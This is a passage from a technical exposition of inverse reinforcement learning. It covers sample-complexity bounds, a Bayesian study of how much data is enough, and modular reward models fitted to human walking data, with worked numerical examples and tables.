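They also show that querying every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the transition function is the same at every step, the H³ factor in the rate becomes H².

Those constants are large. For a grid with 144 states and four actions, runs of 20 decisions, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1/32, the lower bound for an unchanging transition function is about 1.4 million queries, and the upper bound is roughly 310 billion. These figures are impractical for planning an experiment, but they show how the requirement grows. Doubling the number of states raises the lower bound to about 5.3 million, nearly four times as many.

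The number of states, S, increases the data needed in two ways. The program has to learn about every state, and in the hardest environments an action can lead to a large share of all the states, so the program has to estimate on the order of S probabilities for each action in each state. The second effect should be much smaller for movement across a room, where a step can end on only a few squares.

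The main theorems of Metelli and colleagues also assume that the program already knows the expert's policy. It uses the queries only to learn the transition function, or how the environment responds to actions, which Ramachandran and Amir's observer knows from the start. So none of the 1.4 million queries is a demonstration.

Errors in learning the environment can still affect the inferred reward, especially when the observer allows only one reward per state. Suppose an expert picks an action that leads to place X slightly more often than the alternative does, and otherwise to place Y. X must then be at least as good as Y. If the observer mistakenly estimates that the action leads to X slightly less often than the alternative, the conclusion flips. Metelli and colleagues use a case like this to show that a tiny error in the estimated transitions can move the feasible set by at least 1, on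 a scale from −1 to 1. The Boltzmann likelihood reduces the problem because under it the choice between nearly identical actions is almost random, and so provides little evidence about the reward.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, count runs in a fixed record, which is closer to the walking experiment. When the record consists of complete expert trajectories, their method needs at most on the order of H³S log N / ε² of them. A value function gives the total reward expected from each state, and N, the *covering number*, is roughly how many value functions the observer would have to list for every candidate to be close to one on the list. With no restrictions on the candidates, log N grows in proportion to S, so the requirement again grows with S². If the observer has a shortlist of 1,000 candidates, log N is at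 most about 7, even with 144 states. The other factor of S remains because the method still has to learn the transitions from the record.

If someone other than the expert made the records, the amount of data needed also depends on a factor C*, which compares how often the policy of interest makes each move with how often that move appears in the records. If the policy makes a move that never appears in the records, C* is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

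The requirement may not need to grow with S² in ordinary tasks. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues has the smaller of S and A in place of the second S, which is 4 instead of 144 on a grid with 144 states and four actions. They attribute the gap to technicalities of the proof and leave open whether it can be closed.

Lazzati and colleagues show that the amount of data needed depends on what is being estimated. They first prove that finding the whole feasible set takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, S, even if a few known features describe both the rewards and the transitions. The difficulty comes from not knowing the expert's policy, and they give an efficient algorithm for when it is known. They then propose an easier target, which is to estimate how far the expert falls short of the best policy under any candidate reward. This requires only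 the expert's average total under that reward and the best total any policy could achieve.

If each of the A actions in each of the S states has its own reward, the number of expert trajectories needed grows at most in proportion to SA. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, d replaces SA, because the observer needs only the expert's average total for each feature. For a walker with three features on the 144-state grid, the factor falls from 576 to 3. The observer still has to explore the environment to find the best achievable total reward, and the amount of exploration needed still depends on S unless features also describe the transitions.

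| Work | What it counts | What has to be accurate | Growth, ignoring constants and most logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator queries | The feasible set | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | Expert trajectories | Value functions, averaged over the states the expert visits | H³S log N / ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues, separate rewards | Expert trajectories | The expert's shortfall under a candidate reward | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² |
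| Lazzati and colleagues, d features | Expert trajectories | The expert's shortfall under a candidate reward | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² |

Under the easier target, a reward can count as almost compatible with the demonstrations and still lead an apprentice to a bad choice. Suppose a candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. The expert who eats the muffin falls only 0.01 short under this reward, so it counts as almost compatible. But an apprentice who acted on it would eat the soup and lose 2. Lazzati and colleagues accept this drawback on the grounds that an expert who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how the cake compares with the soup.

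### Why the bounds do not describe a posterior

These theorems cover the hardest environment of a given size, while a posterior depends on the particular environment and record. Metelli and colleagues list results adapted to the individual problem among the open questions. In the two-exit example, suppose an observer wants to distinguish a walker who values only the right exit from one who values both equally. The first walker still goes left 12% of the time, so the evidence builds up more slowly than in the unbroken run of right moves considered earlier. Each crossing adds about 0.33 to the log odds on average, so it takes about 14 crossings to get from even odds to 99 to 1. With the same number of states, it would take about 925 crossings if the first walker valued the left exit at 0.9 instead of 0.

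The theorems of Metelli, Zhao and Lazzati and their colleagues also assume that the expert acts optimally, so any action the expert takes must be among the best, however often the expert takes it. A Boltzmann walker, by contrast, eventually takes every action in every state, so an observer who applied the optimal-expert rule to its actions would conclude that all actions are equally good everywhere. Bayesian inference gets most of its information from how often the expert takes each action, and occasional mistakes are useful because they show which alternatives the expert considers nearly as good. An expert with an η of 2 would eat the cake about as often as the muffin and almost never eat the soup, which would rule out the reward that favours soup.

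### Testing whether a record is large enough

The bounds give no usable number for a particular study, so an observer can simulate the study instead. Hossain, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this for people with multiple sclerosis in *A Bayesian Approach for Quantifying Data Scarcity when Modeling Human Behavior*. Each sample was one person's day, divided into five intervals from waking to bedtime. The states included pain, fatigue and recent activity, and the actions included how active the person was and whether they reported their symptoms.

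Their method starts before the main data collection. It draws a set of reward weights from the prior, simulates a number of days of behaviour with those weights, and computes the posterior from the simulated days. It then measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, using a quantity called the *information gain*. This is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of posterior density divided by prior density. Repeating the process 60 times at each sample size gives an expected information gain, which came very close to

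9.35 ln(n) + 31.51

for n days. The researchers estimated the transition function from a pilot sample of 42 days from six people.

They set the most data they could collect at 10,000 days, at a cost of about $300,000, and aimed for 80% of the information expected from that many days. According to the curve, reaching this target would take 807 days, or about 116 people for a week each, and cost $23,200. Changing the width of the prior hardly altered the number of days. They then analysed 707 real days from 101 other participants and found that these yielded about 84% of the maximum information, so by their criterion the study needed no more data.

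The 80% is a share of the information expected from the maximum number of days chosen at the start, not a level of accuracy. Because the curve keeps rising, the number of days needed to reach 80% depends on that maximum. With the same curve, it would take about 128 days if the maximum were 1,000 and about 5,100 if it were 100,000. The curve also implies that seven days, the amount one participant contributed, would give 42% of the information expected from 10,000 days, but that figure would be a poor guide to how well seven days describe one person.

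Here too, the results depend on whether the target is the weights or the policy. The real data gave more information about the weights than the researchers expected from the simulations, but less about the policy. The posterior also still had many separate peaks. The ten most probable sets of weights in the sample were widely scattered but led to similar policies. This is the ambiguity described earlier, and collecting more days of the same kind of data would not remove it.

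Hossain and colleagues did not test full-reward inference either. They inferred 46 feature weights because they considered a separate reward for each state and action too much for most Bayesian algorithms. Their features allow up to 38,400 states and 192 actions, which would mean more than seven million rewards. They also pooled all the participants into one model, so the 707 days of data describe a typical patient rather than any individual.

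An observer who mainly wants a good policy can stop collecting data once large losses have become improbable. To check this, the observer samples reward functions from the posterior and computes how much an apprentice would lose under each one by following the chosen policy. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Brown and Niekum that uses Bayesian IRL to put an upper bound on this loss. In the two-exit example, after three moves to the right, there was still a 15% chance that the walker valued both exits equally. Going right would lose nothing if so, and the probability of any loss is about 0.2%. Three decisions are therefore enough to choose an exit in that room, though not to learn the reward. If the right exit were ten steps further away, the apprentice would still head for it, but would then have a 15% chance of losing about 0.65.

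## What does a modular model assume, and how is it fitted?

Full-reward inference needs more data as the number of states grows, and each part added to a task multiplies the number of states. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated bunny on a grid of 25 squares. If the bunny only has to reach a certain square, there are 25 states, one for each place it can be. Adding a wolf to avoid, which can also be on any square, brings the total to 625 states, and adding a piece of food brings it to 15,625. A designer can avoid most of this growth by treating the wolf and the food as separate tasks. The wolf task depends only on the positions of the bunny and the wolf, and the food task only on those of the bunny and the food. Each task has 625 states, for a total of 1,250.

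### Modules in reinforcement learning

Researchers first divided tasks in this way to make learning easier for programs. In 2003, Sprague and Ballard presented the GM-Sarsa(0) algorithm, which treats each goal as its own Markov decision process. The processes are linked only because the agent has to take one action for all of them. Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the results, but policies found separately may work badly together. GM-Sarsa(0) searches for policies that do well in the context of the whole task.

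In the same year, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) described an agent made of simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Simpkins and Isbell consider this equivalent to GM-Sarsa.

The agent's overall policy depends on how its subagents learn. Q-learning, a standard method, values each step as if the subagent's own best next step will follow. If the bunny's food module uses Q-learning, it will put a high value on a square beside the wolf when there is food just beyond, even though the bunny will run away once it gets there. Sarsa, another standard method, values each step by what the whole agent actually does next. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every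 subagent uses Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

Adding Q-values also requires the modules to measure reward on the same scale. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a bunny trained with GM-Sarsa got a lower overall score because that module now had too much weight. This is inconvenient for a programmer who wants to combine modules written by different people, but someone observing a walker is trying to infer the modules' relative scale.

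In the work described below, "modular" means that the agent's task and reward are divided into parts. Vroman (2014) instead uses the word for an algorithm whose inference procedure is divided into parts. Dividing the procedure adds no assumption about what the agent values, so it gives no reason to expect that fewer demonstrations will be enough.

### The assumptions

Rothkopf and Ballard turned this design for an agent into a theory of the person an observer is watching. The theory makes five assumptions:

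- Each module has its own states, such as the walker's distance and direction from an obstacle.
- A module's next state depends only on its present state and the action.
- A module's reward depends only on that module's state and the action.
- The walker takes one action at a time, and it affects every module.
- The Q-value of an action for the whole task is the sum of its Q-values in the modules.

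The assumption about transitions suits the virtual room well. A step to the left changes the walker's position relative to a sphere by the same amount wherever the cubes are, because the cubes vanish on contact and never block the way. Solid cubes would break the assumption, since they would sometimes block a step towards a sphere and the target module's state doesn't include them.

Rothkopf and Ballard's formal version assumes more than it needs to. They multiply the modules' transition probabilities together, which implies that chance disturbances affect each module independently. That would not hold on a slippery floor, where one slide would change the walker's position relative to both the sphere and the cube. But expected rewards add up whether or not the disturbances are linked, so each module only has to predict its own next state correctly.

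Rothkopf and Ballard cite a 2009 experiment by Gershman, Pesaran and Daw as evidence that people's brains can work this way. Participants moved both hands at once and received a separate reward for each. A model that learned a separate value for each hand's movement described their choices better than one that learned values for pairs of movements, and activity in reward-related brain areas reflected the separate values. This supports the idea that people can split up a task when its rewards come separately, but it is weaker evidence that a walker splits a room into paths, cubes and spheres, a division that the researchers chose.

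People also may not add up the modules' values when they act. A walker might attend to one module at a time and choose the next step using that module alone. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of attention-based scheduling but leave open whether it would explain human behaviour better.

### How large is the saving?

In Rothkopf and Ballard's simulations, an avatar walks along a pavement with targets and obstacles on it. The state for the target and obstacle modules is the distance and direction to an object, while the state for the path module includes the distance from the centre line. The observer divides these distances into levels that are narrow nearby and wider further away. Half of the levels for objects cover the first two metres, and half of the remaining levels cover the next two.

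The three modules have 121 states each, or 363 in all. A joint description needs a state for every combination of module states, which makes 121³, or more than 1.7 million. With five actions, the modules require 1,815 Q-values and the joint task requires over 8 million. Rothkopf and Ballard knew of no IRL method that could infer the full joint reward function.

The difference in computation is even larger. Zhang and colleagues explain that one round of value iteration, a common planning method, takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is about 220,000 for these modules, compared with about 16 trillion for the joint task.

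The 1.7 million figure comes from multiplying the sizes of the modules' state spaces. Another joint description could be smaller, like the one that gave the virtual room 8,160 states. The observer infers only the three weights, not a separate unknown for each of the 363 module states.

### Planning once for each module

Rothkopf and Ballard decide in advance what earns a reward. The avatar earns the target reward for reaching a target, the obstacle reward for not running into an obstacle, and the path reward for being on the walkway. The observer sets each reward to 1 and computes the optimal Q-values for each module separately, which produces three tables of unit-reward Q-values.

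Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its Q-values by the same number. In the room with one sphere and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the step that left the walker two steps from the sphere had a Q-value of 0.81. If the sphere were worth 3 instead of 1, the Q-value would be 2.43. The same table therefore works for every positive weight, and the Q-value for the whole task is

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s₁, a) + w₂Q₂(s₂, a) + w₃Q₃(s₃, a)

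Here Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the unit-reward Q-values, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the modules' states, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the module weights.

The modular method does all its planning before the observer looks at the demonstrations, whereas PolicyWalk recomputes Q-values for every proposal. The observer may not need to know the transition function, because the tables can come from simulation.

However, each table assumes that the walker will go on to do whatever is best for that one module. Their sum can therefore overestimate what the walker will get, as *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows. Russell and Zimdars's guarantee for Sarsa applies to values that reflect what the whole agent does. Those values depend on the weights, because a walker who cares more about cubes will take different steps later. To use them, the observer would have to plan again for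 every candidate set of weights.

### Why the weights sum to one

Rothkopf and Ballard require the weights to sum to one because the likelihood could otherwise keep rising as the weights grew. This can happen if every recorded step is the best one under a single set of weights, since doubling those weights makes every step more probable. A few clear mistakes in the record would stop the likelihood from rising indefinitely.

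They present this rule as a way to avoid the ambiguity in ordinary IRL. The rule settles the scale of the rewards, and fixing the shape of each module's reward rules out changes such as a hidden reward for dark squares. But neither resolves the ambiguity in the room where the path runs from sphere to sphere.

Fixing both the sum of the weights and the inverse temperature η can also distort the weights. Suppose a walker has an η of 2 and weights of 0.6 for spheres and 0.4 for the path. The walker chooses between a step worth 1 to the target module and 0 to the path module, and a step worth the reverse. The walker takes the step towards the sphere about 60% of the time. An observer who assumes an η of 1 and weights that sum to 1 will infer weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which overstate the walker's preference for spheres. If the weights could have any sum, 1.2 and 0.8 would fit the same choices and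 keep the right proportions, but the observer would need to see other kinds of decision to distinguish them from 0.7 and 0.3.

### Sampling or a single best estimate

The Bayesian version of Rothkopf and Ballard's method uses a *Dirichlet distribution* as its prior. This is a distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to one, with a parameter αₙ for each weight. The prior mean of a weight is its αₙ divided by the sum of all the parameters. An observer who thinks the walker cares most about the path could set the path's parameter to 3 and the others to 1, which gives prior means of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

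Rothkopf and Ballard suggest setting all three parameters to 0.5 for an observer with no such opinion. This prior, which they call noninformative, favours walkers who care almost entirely about one module. Its density at weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is about 19 times its density at equal weights. Setting all the parameters to 1 would make the density the same everywhere. The choice of prior matters most when the observer has seen only a few decisions.

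The sampling algorithm, Gridwalk, is a simpler version of PolicyWalk. It starts from a random set of weights and proposes another set on a grid, whose weights also sum to one. It then multiplies each table by its proposed weight, adds the results, and accepts or rejects the proposal by the same rule as PolicyWalk.

With so few weights, the observer could compute the posterior probability of every set of weights on a grid instead of using a random walk. A grid for three weights has 66 possible sets at a spacing of 0.1 and 5,151 at a spacing of 0.01. Sampling becomes more useful as the number of modules rises, since ten modules would have 92,378 possible sets even at a spacing of 0.1.

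Rothkopf and Ballard's other approach is maximum likelihood, which means finding the single set of weights that makes the recorded decisions most probable. They add a term called a Lagrange multiplier to make the weights sum to one, but this can turn the solution into a saddle point, which a program that only climbs uphill may fail to find. They therefore minimise the square of the slope to find the point where the slope is zero.

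They also add an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Such a penalty usually pushes small weights to exactly zero, which is useful when there are many candidate modules and the walker cares about only a few. It can do much less here, because if the weights are positive and sum to one, the penalty is the same for every set of weights. It can have an effect only when the program tries negative weights or weights very close to zero. For instance, weights of 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1 sum to one, but their absolute values sum to 1.4.

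Rothkopf and Ballard report that the penalty improved their estimates significantly. But they chose its strength by trying different values on simulated walkers and keeping the one that brought the estimates closest to the true weights, which are unknown for real people. They also tested only the maximum likelihood versions in the simulations, so the results don't directly show how well the Dirichlet prior and Gridwalk represent uncertainty.

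### A reward and a discount factor for each module

Zhang and colleagues replace the tables with a formula. If an action leaves the walker at distance d from an object, its Q-value for that object is

r × γᵈ

where r is the module's reward and γ is the module's own discount factor. The formula is exact for a single reward that the walker heads straight towards. Their argument for it is partly psychological. A person entering a room for the first time can hardly have memorised a table of values for it, but could judge a few distances and combine them quickly.

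The discount factor γ determines how far an object's influence reaches. With a γ of 0.9, an object five steps away keeps 59% of its full value, and with a γ of 0.3 it keeps about 0.2%. The fit can therefore distinguish a walker who strongly dislikes cubes only when they are close from one who mildly dislikes them but keeps well away. Rothkopf and Ballard's three weights cannot represent that difference because the shape of each table is fixed.

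The observer needs decisions at several distances to separate r from γ. Suppose one step would leave the walker two steps from a sphere and another would leave them four steps away. A walker with an r of 1 and a γ of 0.9 gains about 0.154 by taking the closer step. So does a walker with an r of 0.82 and a γ of 0.5, so the observer cannot use this choice to tell them apart. If the distances are eight and ten steps instead, the gain is about 0.08 for the first walker and 0.002 for the second.

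The formula works less naturally for obstacles, whose r is negative. It values each step as if the walker will then head straight into the cube, but someone avoiding cubes will not do that. The result resembles a repelling force that weakens with distance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to artificial potential fields, a robotics technique in which goals attract a robot and obstacles repel it.

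Giving each module its own discount factor also changes what the observer is estimating. Laroche and colleagues note that if the modules share one discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards leads to the same weighted sum of their total returns. If γ is 0.9 for spheres and 0.5 for cubes, the weighted sum of returns may describe the walker's choices well, but it is no longer the expected total reward under a single discount factor. The fitted numbers are therefore better understood as a description of how the walker chooses than as the reward function of one ordinary Markov decision process.

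### Several objects at once

The 2013 method uses only the nearest object in each module, while Zhang and colleagues add up the values of all the objects. Suppose a walker has one sphere two steps to the left and a cluster of three spheres four steps to the right. Each sphere has an r of 1, and γ is 0.8.

A step to the left puts the walker one step from the single sphere and five from the cluster, for a total of 0.8 + 3 × 0.328, or about 1.78. A step to the right puts the walker three steps from both, for a total of 4 × 0.512, or about 2.05. The step towards the cluster therefore scores higher. If only the nearest sphere counted, the step to the left would score higher, with 0.8 against 0.512. The model represents the path in the same way, as a row of waypoints that disappear once the walker has visited them.

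Zhang and colleagues fit the model by setting η to 1 and looking for the rewards and discount factors that make the recorded steps most probable. A search for both at once can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With the discount factors fixed, any locally best solution is also the best overall. They therefore try every combination of discount factors on a grid and find the best rewards for each.

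This works for three modules but becomes slow with many. With ten values of γ per module, three modules require 1,000 separate fits and ten modules require ten billion. The search therefore grows exponentially with the number of modules, even though the computation for planning no longer does. The result is one reward and one discount factor per module, with no posterior to show how uncertain they are.

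### The penalty as limited attention

Zhang and colleagues subtract an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, from the log-likelihood. Because their rewards do not have to sum to one, this penalty can push a reward to zero. It has the same effect as Ramachandran and Amir's Laplacian prior, except that it applies to whole modules.

They interpret the penalty as a limit on attention. A driver may pass hundreds of objects but attend to only a few, so most of the possible modules should have no influence on the next decision. In this interpretation, λ represents the driver's mental capacity. An earlier presentation of the work, *Modeling Sensorimotor Behavior through Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Discount Factors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), also said that one of its improvements on the 2013 method was learning which of several nearby objects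 a person attends to.

The penalty in the published formula is a crude measure of attention. Each module has a single reward for the whole record, so a reward of zero for the cube module means that cubes had no influence at any point. The fit cannot show that a walker overlooked one cube and noticed the next, or distinguish someone who never noticed the cubes from someone who saw them and didn't care. The walking data also do not test whether the penalty measures attention, because the best value of λ was close to zero with only three modules.

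### One choice or several?

The two methods also differ in how they turn Q-values into probabilities. In both papers the starting point is the Boltzmann likelihood, also called a softmax. Zhang and colleagues add up the modules' Q-values and apply one softmax to the totals:

P(a | s) = exp(η Σₙ Qₙ(a)) / Σ_b exp(η Σₙ Qₙ(b))

Here Qₙ(a) is the value of action a in module n, including its weight or reward. Rothkopf and Ballard begin with the same expression but then rewrite it as a separate softmax for each module, multiplied together:

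Πₙ [exp(η Qₙ(a)) / Σ_b exp(η Qₙ(b))]

The two expressions are not equal. Suppose there are two modules and two actions. The actions have values of 1 and 0 in one module and 0 and 1 in the other, and η is 1. Both actions have a total value of 1, so the single softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. With separate softmaxes, each action gets 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197. These add up to 0.393, but they should add up to 1 because the walker must take one of the two actions.

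The product is the probability that two people, each consulting one module and choosing independently, would both pick that action. The missing 0.607 is the probability that they would pick different actions, which a single agent cannot do. Dividing 0.197 by 0.393, the probability that they agree, excludes those cases and gives the correct 0.5.

The product equals the correct probability multiplied by the chance of agreement. This would not affect the estimates if the chance of agreement were always 0.393, but that chance changes with the weights. Maximising the product therefore favours weights that make agreement more likely, even if they predict the walker's steps less well.

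For example, a walker might have weights of 0.7 for spheres and 0.3 for the path, with unit-reward values of 1 or 0 and an η of 1. The table shows the sphere weight that each version would return from unlimited data.

| Decisions in the record | Single softmax | Separate softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| One step serves the sphere, the other the path | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| One step serves both, the other neither | Any weight fits equally well | 0.50 |
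| Equal numbers of each kind | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When the sphere and the path lie in different directions, separate softmaxes exaggerate the walker's preference. If negative weights are not allowed, any true sphere weight above about 0.74 would be estimated as 1. When the sphere lies on the path, the single softmax correctly leaves every weight equally likely under a uniform prior. Separate softmaxes instead give equal weights, and more data make this answer look more certain. After 1,000 such decisions, the posterior would be centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, even for a walker who cares only about spheres.

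In the even mixture, the two errors almost cancel. This may be why the problem had little visible effect in Rothkopf and Ballard's simulations, where the estimated weights were close to the true ones. The avatar kept meeting new layouts, so targets, obstacles and the path probably favored the same direction about as often as opposite ones. Rothkopf and Ballard's equations for the maximum likelihood fit also use separate softmaxes, so the simulation program probably did too. An observer who applied those equations to a room with most of the spheres along the path could not assume the errors would cancel.

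Unlike the earlier objective, the one Zhang and colleagues use makes the probabilities of the walker's possible actions add up to one. It also lets the likelihood stay flat when the demonstrations cannot distinguish two modules. These changes matter more than the paper's description of the objective as "slightly different" suggests.

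## Why should fewer parameters need fewer demonstrations?

A record holds a fixed number of decisions. If every decision depends on the same weight, the observer can use all of them to estimate it. But when each state has its own value, the observer has to divide the decisions among the states, leaving only a few to estimate each value.

### How much one decision reveals

*Fisher information* measures how much an observation helps to determine an unknown number. Suppose a walker has two possible steps, and their unit-reward Q-values in the target module differ by ΔQ. If the walker takes the first step with probability p, one decision provides this much information about the target weight:

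(ηΔQ)² × p(1 − p)

Suppose ηΔQ is 1, and the path favours the other step about as strongly as the target favours this one. The walker is then nearly indifferent, so p is near 0.5 and the decision provides information of about 0.25. Information from separate decisions adds up, and the standard error of a good estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. No unbiased estimate can have a smaller standard error, and Breheny (2025) explains in *Likelihood* that both maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates reach this limit in large samples.

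Rothkopf and Ballard's simulated avatar makes 300 decisions in one 40-metre run. If each decision provided 0.25 units of Fisher information about a weight, the total would be 75 and the weight's standard error would be about 0.12.

Suppose the observer gives each of the target module's 121 states its own value. Assume that the 300 decisions are spread evenly across the states and that each gives information about only one value. Each value then gets about 2.5 decisions and has a standard error of about 1.27, eleven times as large. To bring every standard error down to 0.12, the observer would need 36,300 decisions, or 121 runs.

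Even 1.27 is optimistic, because the square-root rule applies to large samples. With two or three decisions per value, a nearly indifferent walker will often make the same choice each time. A more extreme value will then always fit better, so about 46 of the 121 values would have no finite maximum likelihood estimate. A prior keeps the estimates finite, but they then depend more on the prior than on the demonstrations. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1, the posterior standard deviation of each separate value would still be about 0.79, compared with 0.11 for the shared weight.

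For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that each choice informs the observer about only one value. In full-reward inference, a single step provides evidence about many states, but only about combinations of their rewards. A walker heading for a corner may want the corner or something on the way to it. The real ratio could therefore be smaller or larger than eleven. Walkers also don't visit states evenly, so some values would get far fewer than 2.5 decisions.

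The figure of 0.25 is also a high estimate. In the earlier room with one sphere, the two steps had Q-values of 0.81 and about 0.66. With an η of 1, a decision between them provides only about 0.006 units of information, even if something else makes the walker indifferent. The observer would need about 42 times as many decisions to reach the same precision. This would slow both models equally, so the shared weight would keep its advantage.

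### The cost of predicting with unknown parameters

An observer may care more about predicting the walker's next step than about the weights. One way to score predictions is *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the action the walker then took. Its unit is the nat. An observer who has to learn the parameters along the way loses more than one who knew them from the start. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that for a Bayesian observer the total excess grows as

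(d/2) ln T + constant

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of observations.

Their result covers independent draws from one distribution, but in a walk each step determines the next state. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends the result to data that depend on the past and to predictions that depend on a given input, such as the walker's state.

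The formula's ½ ln T per parameter comes from how precisely the observer can locate each parameter. Suppose a parameter lies between 0 and 1, and the observer starts with a uniform prior. After T decisions, the observer can locate the parameter to within about 1/√T, and all values that close to the truth predict the record almost equally well. The prior gave this range about 1/√T of its probability, so the observer's predictions give the whole record at least about 1/√T of the probability that the true value gives it. The negative logarithm of 1/√T is ½ ln T, and each further parameter adds the same amount.

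For 300 decisions, ½ ln T is about 2.85 nats. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives these figures:

| What the observer infers | Parameters | Total excess, in nats | Excess per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weights that sum to one | 2 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| A reward and a discount factor for each of three modules | 6 | 17 | 0.06 |
| A separate value for each of the 363 module states | 363 | 1,035 | 3.45 |

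An excess of 0.06 is small. It means the observer typically gives the walker's actual step about 94% of the probability that someone who knew all six parameters would give it. The 3.45 in the last row is meaningless because the formula assumes many decisions per parameter, and that row has less than one. Even an observer who guessed uniformly among the avatar's five actions would lose only 1.61 nats per decision.

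Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, give a bound that holds for a record of any length. It applies to logistic regression, in which the log odds of one action over another are a weighted sum of known inputs. A choice between two steps has exactly this form when the observer infers module weights and the tables of Q-values are fixed. Full-reward inference does not, because the best policy changes with the rewards, so the bound is only a rough guide there. If the inputs are not too large and the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation ν, the excess is at most

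‖θ‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) ln(1 + Tν²/(4d))

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared true parameters. With ν = 1 and six parameters of about 1 each, the bound for 300 decisions is about 11 nats. With 363 parameters of the same size, the bound is about 216 nats, which makes it useless, because an observer who always gave each of the two steps a probability of 0.5 would lose only 208 nats.

About 182 of the 216 nats come from the distance between the true values and the centre of the prior. A prior centred on the true values would reduce the bound to 34 nats, or 0.11 per decision. A good prior can therefore provide some of the benefit of having fewer parameters, which fits Choi and Kim's finding that a better prior greatly improved their estimates.

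Keeping the whole posterior also helps. If an observer predicts from only the most probable parameters, Kakade and Ng guarantee that its loss is at most about four times that of the best fixed parameters, plus a further penalty. Both guarantees compare the observer with the best fixed parameters, so they are of little use if even those parameters describe the walker badly.

No method can entirely avoid the loss that each parameter adds. *Logistic Regression Regret* (Shamir, 2020) proves that when d is small compared with T, any method must lose about (d/2) ln T in the worst case. One of the paper's proofs divides the record into segments that each provide information about a single parameter, the same simplification as in the calculation with 121 values.

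Adding parameters can increase the excess by less than this formula suggests. Shamir shows that the excess of some Bayesian algorithms grows more slowly than d when the sum of the parameters' absolute values is limited. A reward that is large in a few states and zero elsewhere meets this condition, so an observer who assumes such a reward may need less data even without dividing the task into modules.

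Hossain and colleagues' simulations of people with multiple sclerosis allow a rough check on the formula. The expected information gain they measured equals the excess log loss averaged over the prior, so with 46 weights it should eventually grow by 23 nats for each unit of ln n. Their curve grew by 9.35 nats per unit, the rate the formula gives for about 19 weights. Their samples may have been too small for the formula to apply, or the simulated days may have carried information about only some combinations of the weights. The second explanation would fit their finding that widely scattered sets of weights led to similar policies.

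### Targets that always stand behind obstacles

A model with few parameters still needs demonstrations that separate them. Suppose every sphere stands one step behind a cube, and the walker approaches along the line through both. A step that leaves the walker d steps from the cube leaves them d + 1 steps from the sphere. If a sphere is worth r, hitting a cube costs c, and γ is 0.9 for both modules, the two Q-values add up to

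0.9ᵈ⁺¹ × r − 0.9ᵈ × c = 0.9ᵈ × (0.9r − c)

The walker's choices depend only on 0.9r − c. Someone who values spheres at 1 and cubes at −0.4 walks exactly like someone who values them at 2 and −1.3, because 0.9r − c is 0.5 for both. After watching a thousand crossings, the observer would know this value very precisely but still could not tell which of the two walkers made the crossings. Requiring the weights to sum to one could single out an answer, but that answer would come from the rule and the assumed η.

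In most rooms, two modules are only partly confounded. The next table applies the earlier calculation to two modules, each with a typical ηΔQ of 1, and a walker who is always nearly indifferent. The correlation in the table is between the two modules' Q-value differences across the recorded decisions.

| Correlation | Standard error of each weight after 300 decisions | Decisions needed for a standard error of 0.12 |
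|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | about 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | No limit | No number is enough |

Changing the layout is much more effective for estimating the weights than repeating it. Suppose 270 of the 300 decisions come from rooms where every sphere is behind a cube, and 30 come from a room with a sphere standing alone. The observer can estimate the sphere weight from those 30 decisions with a standard error of about 0.37, then use the other 270 to estimate the cube weight. Another 30,000 decisions from the confounded rooms would leave the sphere weight's standard error at about 0.37. Rothkopf and Ballard avoided this problem in their simulations by drawing a new layout after every 300 decisions.

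Even with confounding, the observer can predict well in the same kind of room. Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem requires every combination of the parameters to affect the data, but another of their theorems drops this condition and still limits the excess loss to about (d/2) ln T. The observer can therefore predict the walker's steps well in rooms where spheres stand behind cubes, but cannot predict how strongly the walker will head for a sphere standing alone.

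### Four advantages that modular models combine

Modular models have few reward parameters, small state spaces and known reward locations, and planning in them takes little compute. These properties affect how much demonstration data the models need in different ways, though researchers often treat them as one advantage.

The saving in the calculations above comes from having few reward parameters. These can be module weights, feature weights or something else, as long as the decisions make it possible to tell them apart.

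A smaller state space reduces the number of unknowns only if each state has its own reward. A model with three weights has three unknowns no matter how many states there are. Describing states relative to objects still helps the observer combine records from different rooms, since "two steps left of a sphere" can occur in any room.

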